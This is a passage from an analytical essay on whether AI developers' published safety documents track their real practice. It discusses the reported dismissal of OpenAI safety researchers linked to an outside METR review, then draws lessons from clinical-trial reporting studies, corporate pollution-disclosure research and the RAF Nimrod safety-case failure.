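Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside review. Wang was a programme manager. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure.

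OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It later called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It didn't describe the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the breach.

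The researchers replied on October 8 with a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information, a news site, and denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. Each also gave a separate account.

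| Researcher | What the researcher said about the dismissal |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI said, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job |
| Wang | OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it |
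| Balesni | The three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. The letter adds that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them |

The timing gives outsiders some reason for suspicion. METR published its findings in late August, and about a month later its main technical contact at OpenAI lost their job, which would be an effective way to discourage employees from cooperating frankly with auditors. But the same facts fit OpenAI's account. Someone who handles confidential material for an outside review has more opportunities to break the rules on sharing it, and a company that lets auditors in needs such rules. Korbak and Wang also reported separate reasons, which fit OpenAI's claim of several violations at least as well as they fit a single plan to remove critics.

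Joshua Achiam, who left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, didn't think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, 凤凰网 reports, but he said it mattered a great deal what kind of information they had allegedly mishandled. OpenAI has not said what kind it was. The dismissal would look very bad if Korbak gave METR evidence that the review needed about the breach, but it would look like ordinary discipline if the information was an unrelated trade secret. METR could help settle part of the dispute by saying whether it received anything outside its agreement with OpenAI.

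The effect on other staff doesn't depend on OpenAI's motive. Employees who can't tell which conversation got a colleague fired may avoid all such conversations, including permitted ones. The letter said that former colleagues had already become afraid to speak. It also raised the concern that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or reduce outside auditors' access. Either step would remove some of the best evidence about the company's practice.

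### How much employees' accounts can prove

Testimony is most useful when it is specific enough for the company to refute. In 2023 OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of its computing power to Superalignment, a new team working on how to control highly advanced AI. Lawfare recounts that Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in 2024 and wrote that it had been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2%. These figures suggest that OpenAI was far behind schedule, which no system card or framework would have revealed. They don't prove that it broke its promise, because it had planned the work over four years and dissolved the team after less than one.

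A claim that a culture is broken is harder to test. Two honest employees could disagree about it because they worked in different teams, or because one compares OpenAI with a nuclear plant and the other with a typical start-up. French-Owen and Robinson both described OpenAI from the inside, but their accounts give very different impressions of the company.

Former employees may also have reasons to exaggerate. Those who have lost their jobs want to defend their reputations, and those who resign on principle want the principle to seem important. After Robinson's essay, some online commenters proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. That would be useful to know, but still owning shares can make a critic more credible, because the critic loses money if the criticism damages the company.

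Most of the employee accounts in this section come from OpenAI, whose former employees have campaigned for the right to warn the public about AI risks. Judging a company's practice by its number of public critics would penalise companies whose staff feel free to speak.

Contracts also affect what the public hears. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in 2024. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it uses such clauses only in specific cases where both sides agree not to disparage each other. Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict some public disclosures, but not reports to regulators or within the company. A former employee may therefore be free to tell a magazine that the culture is broken but unable to publish the test results or internal messages that would support the claim. The contracts may explain some of the vagueness in employees'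 accounts, and the details needed to verify those accounts are more likely to reach a regulator than the public.

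## Evidence from industries where conduct was measured separately

Outsiders who doubt an AI developer's documents have mostly had to rely on incidents and what employees choose to say. Researchers in some other fields have better records. Before a clinical trial starts, its researchers write a protocol, a detailed plan of how they will run it. Large factories in the United States must tell the Environmental Protection Agency how much toxic waste they release. Researchers can compare such records with published reports to test whether careful reporting goes with careful conduct. The evidence from military aviation is instead an official review of how a long safety document failed to prevent the loss of an aircraft.

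### Clinical trials that were better than their papers

*Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (Soares, Daniels and colleagues, 2004) examined the late-stage trials that the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a publicly funded network of cancer researchers in the United States and Canada, had finished since its foundation in 1968. Soares and colleagues searched 58 papers on 56 trials, along with the trial protocols, for standard precautions against bias and chance. The group's statistical office then checked what the trial researchers had actually done.

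| Precaution | In the paper | In the paper or protocol | Done, according to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the next treatment assignment from staff who enrol patients (allocation concealment) | 24 | 58 | 58 |
| Calculating in advance how many patients the trial needs | 9 | 40 | 44 |
| Setting the acceptable risk of a false positive in advance | 6 | 37 | 44 |
| Analysing patients in the group they were assigned to, whatever treatment they got (intention to treat) | 40 | – | 48 |
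| Recording how many patients dropped out | 53 | – | 53 |

A paper's mention of a precaution was good evidence that the researchers had taken it, but its omission was poor evidence that they hadn't. For example, 49 papers did not mention calculating how many patients the trial needed. If the nine papers that did mention it were accurate, 35 of those 49 trials (71%) had done the calculation anyway.

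The group's statistical office had an interest in the study's result, and two of its staff co-wrote the study. For seven of the trials said to have set the risk of a false positive in advance, the only evidence is the office's own statement. Even without such statements, the protocols show a large gap between what the papers reported and the methods, although a protocol shows what researchers planned, which may differ from what they did.

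The choice of trials is a bigger limitation. The group's own committees and the National Cancer Institute had to approve each protocol before a trial could start, so methods were probably better than usual. *Quality of randomised controlled trials* (Handoll, 2004) replied that an "established, motivated, and informed" group was likely to run its trials well, and that not all other disciplines matched it. When nearly everyone takes a precaution, as with allocation concealment here, readers can't use reporting of it to tell careful researchers from careless ones. Soares and colleagues accept that their sample may not be typical. They also cite an earlier study of 63 breast cancer trials, which compared papers with information from the lead investigators and concluded that faulty reporting did reflect faulty methods.

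*Quality of reporting of randomized trials as a measure of methodologic quality* (Huwiler-Müntener, Jüni and colleagues, 2002) used a more varied sample of 60 reports of placebo-controlled trials, published in English-language journals between 1985 and 1997. It scored each report on 25 items, based on a standard checklist called CONSORT, and compared the scores with the trials' use of three precautions. Among the 18 best-reported trials, 89% had adequate blinding, which keeps people from knowing who is getting the placebo, and 72% used an intention-to-treat analysis. Among the 23 worst-reported, the figures were 70% and 39%.

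That looks like a link between reporting and conduct, but common-method bias could explain much of it, because the study judged the trials' methods without protocols. Another of its results supports this suspicion. The median reporting score was 15.0 for the 33 trials that used an intention-to-treat analysis and 14.5 for the 14 that analysed patients by the treatment they received. The other 13 reports presumably didn't make the method clear. Among trials whose method was known, reporting quality was almost unrelated to the method used, though 47 trials are too few to rule out a modest link.

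Later research found the opposite error, in which papers claimed more than the researchers had done. According to *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* (2009), only about 7% of the self-described randomised trials in a broad sample from Chinese medical journals met the criteria for authentic randomisation. An earlier group had contacted the researchers behind 77 such trials and found that two were authentic. Other evaluations had relied on the articles' descriptions of their methods, and some had concluded that the number of authentic trials was rising.

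Claims in the cancer group's papers were far more reliable than those in the other setting. The group had to get reviewers to approve its plans before it began, whereas any researcher could call a study "randomised" in a paper afterwards.

*Quality of radiotherapy reporting in randomized controlled trials of prostate cancer* (2018) found that trials that described their radiotherapy adequately were less likely to show bias in reporting side effects, but no less likely to show bias in reporting whether the treatment worked. The sample was small and both measures concern reporting, so the study is weak evidence about conduct.

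### Opposite results from pollution records

Studies of companies' environmental reports are closer to the AI question because they compare organisations that want to protect their reputations. *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?* (Cho, Maurice and colleagues, 2016), a review of the field, describes two of the best-known studies, which reached opposite conclusions.

In 2002, the accounting researcher Dennis Patten compared what 131 American companies wrote about the environment in their 1990 annual reports with their toxic releases in 1988. After adjusting for size and industry, he found that companies with worse pollution records disclosed more. *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Clarkson, Li and colleagues, 2008) studied 191 companies from the five most polluting industries in the United States and found that the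 cleaner ones disclosed more.

Part of the difference may come from the choice of companies. Patten included industries that don't normally pollute much, which Clarkson and colleagues left out, and the negative link was stronger there. He argued that companies in these industries usually attract little public attention, so a bad pollution record exposes them to new pressure and gives them a reason to write more. But he also found a negative link, though a weaker one, in heavily polluting industries, so the choice of companies probably can't explain the whole reversal.

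The studies also measured disclosure differently. Patten checked whether annual reports discussed topics such as environmental policy, pollution-control equipment and compliance with regulations. A heavy polluter has more to discuss on these topics, and any company can express concern for the environment. Clarkson and colleagues counted only voluntary disclosures, in companies' environmental reports and on their websites, and scored them on an index based on the Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines for sustainability reports.

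The choice of what to count can reverse the result. Suppose a clean company publishes six specific emissions figures and two general statements about the environment, while a dirty one publishes one figure and nine statements. A researcher who counts everything will find that the dirty company discloses more, by ten items to eight, while one who counts only the figures will find that the clean company does, by six to one.

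Even the study with the positive result found some disclosure that seemed designed to protect companies' reputations. Sustainability Reports' *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most* explains that companies shamed by negative media coverage tended to disclose more "soft" information, which is hard to verify, but might not improve their environmental performance.

Even with a better measure of disclosure, the link can be negative. Cho and colleagues describe a 2007 study that applied Clarkson's approach to 74 American companies and found a negative link. In 2011, Clarkson and other researchers also found a negative link among 51 Australian companies.

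### What the pollution studies show together

Cho and colleagues combined 16 studies covering 2,672 companies, giving larger studies more weight. The average correlation between environmental disclosure and performance was 0.013, which is practically zero. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.09 to 0.11, so even a moderate average correlation is unlikely. The average stayed close to zero as they added studies chronologically, and it didn't change when they included estimates for seven more studies that had not published enough data.

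Disclosure may still be informative in some settings, even though the average link is zero. About 82% of the variation between the studies' results was beyond what would be expected by chance, which suggests that the link is positive in some settings and negative in others. In a further check, Cho and colleagues attributed all the variation to chance, but that is hard to reconcile with the 82% figure.

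*The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, a separate review, notes that researchers have tended to blame the variation on inconsistent measures of performance. Cho and colleagues found that differences in the measures of performance or disclosure, the country or the type of industry did not explain it. Only the period of the data helped. But a test with 16 studies could easily miss a real cause, so the explanation for the conflict between Patten's and Clarkson's results remains plausible but unproven.

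The relationship between disclosure and performance may also be U-shaped. A study of 363 American companies and another of 533 Chinese companies both found that the best and worst performers disclosed more than those in the middle. Good performers may disclose more to advertise their record, and bad ones to defend themselves. The correlation can then be close to zero even though disclosure and performance are clearly related. If AI developers behave similarly, the fullest safety documentation will come from both the most careful companies and the most criticized ones.

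The evidence on disclosure after disasters is more consistent. In an earlier study, Patten found that oil companies other than Exxon wrote significantly more about the environment in their annual reports after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989. The size of the increase was related to how large a company was and whether it part-owned the pipeline company involved. The spill had not changed how much these companies polluted, so the extra disclosure must have been a response to pressure. Documents that AI developers publish after a widely reported incident may likewise reflect pressure rather than a change in safety practices.

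Kim and Cheng (2024), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, studied why American companies with poor environmental performance disclose anything. These companies face pressure to disclose but fear the financial consequences. The study found support for an explanation based on financial materiality, or how much the information matters to a company's finances. If that is right, disclosure depends partly on what investors care about, as well as on how the company behaves or wants to appear.

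### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked or overflowed, most likely during mid-air refuelling, and ignited on a very hot pipe. The design flaws behind the fire were decades old. The British government appointed the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

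Regulations introduced in 2002 required every military aircraft to have a safety case, a document that sets out an argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Its purpose was to identify, assess and reduce hazards before they could cause a catastrophe. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

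According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, three organisations produced the Nimrod safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in the work, and very few even knew the safety case existed.

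The safety case listed the fire hazard from the hot pipe as Hazard H73, but BAE Systems had left it "Open" and "Unclassified", which meant nobody had properly assessed it. The company had left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

Anyone who read the reports carefully could have discovered this, and two organisations were supposed to do so. The ministry's team approved the work without reading them carefully, and QinetiQ approved it without reading any of them. The ministry's team then rated H73 as "Tolerable", which the review found plainly wrong. The pipe had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which the review says should have been a "wake up call".

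The independent check therefore existed only on paper. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. This resembles decoupling, but it also involved sincere overconfidence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports a related objection from Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. An AI developer writing a system card for a model it is about to sell faces the same risk.

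Supervision had also weakened while the safety case was being prepared. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* says that the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% and that a layer of supervision above the Nimrod project team disappeared. The team's leader said he felt "abandoned". None of this would have been obvious from the length of the safety case.

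The Nimrod safety case was not an isolated failure. An inquiry into the fatal Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London had already heard that auditors of railway safety cases "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. Haddon-Cave still says that safety cases are "invaluable" when people use them properly.

Neither investigation can show how often safety cases fail, because accidents prompted both. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety and called the evidence for their value "poor".

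### Claims that are hard to fake

Reporting seems to track conduct best when a claim is specific and could be proved false. In the pollution studies, companies under pressure made more of the soft statements that are hard to check. In the cancer trials, the papers reported dropouts as fully as the group's own files did, probably because readers can spot missing patients by comparing the number enrolled with the number in the results.

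Some of what AI developers publish can be checked, such as benchmark results that others can repeat and the names of outside testers. Their accounts of internal testing and security are harder to check, like a company's expressions of concern for the environment. A rating of the checkable claims alone would probably be a better guide to practice than ratings that give both kinds of claim equal credit.

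Checkable claims can still mislead if the company chooses which ones to make. The first study of pollution and disclosure, published in 1980, suggested that poor performers could select information that made them look like good ones. DeepSeek similarly reported accurate results for V4 Pro but chose benchmarks that made the model look good.

### Records written for someone else

Trial researchers write their own protocols, and factories report their own releases to pollution registers. These records are still useful for research because they follow a set form and go to a reviewer or regulator. Trial researchers also write the protocol before they have results, so they can't adjust it to make the outcome look better.

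A safety framework is the nearest thing AI has to a protocol, since it sets out in advance what a developer will do. But no outside body has to approve it before training starts, and the developer can rewrite it. Researchers who want to know what a company originally promised have to compare old versions, as Zhu did. They then need other evidence to find out whether the company followed the plan.

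AI's counterpart to pollution registers is even weaker. Developers must send incident reports to California and detailed model reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public can't read them. AI also lacks a common unit of measurement. Researchers can compare two factories by the toxic waste they release, but two developers may test for dangerous capabilities using different tasks and thresholds. Even if regulators gave them confidential access, researchers would have to decide what counts as equally good practice at companies with very different models.

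A register doesn't by itself make companies' own reports more honest. The companies in Patten's study had their toxic releases on record, and the worse polluters still wrote more about the environment. The register made it possible to discover this, but AI researchers can't yet run the same test.

### Penalties and competent readers

Penalties for false reporting should help in theory, but there is little evidence from these fields. None of the studies above compared organisations that faced such penalties with similar ones that didn't. Cho and colleagues found no stronger link between disclosure and performance as environmental regulation tightened, but stricter pollution limits are different from penalties for misleading reports. The Nimrod's safety case was poor even though the law required it.

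AI developers now face fines for some false statements, but a regulator has to prove that a statement is false, which is hard without an independent record of what the company did. Penalties for false claims also do little about omissions. A company with cautious lawyers might respond by publishing less, and the cancer trials show how poorly outsiders can judge conduct that goes unreported.

The Nimrod case adds the condition that a competent person has to read the document and challenge it, which the statistical studies can't test. Public AI safety documents meet this condition fairly well, since journalists, rival researchers and campaigners read major system cards closely, as the Midas Project did with the one for GPT-5.3-Codex. But these readers can't see the equivalent of the Nimrod's list of open hazards unless the developer publishes it.

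Reviewers with confidential access can examine more. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it did the kind of work that QinetiQ had failed to do. But developers still decide what these reviewers may see, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach.
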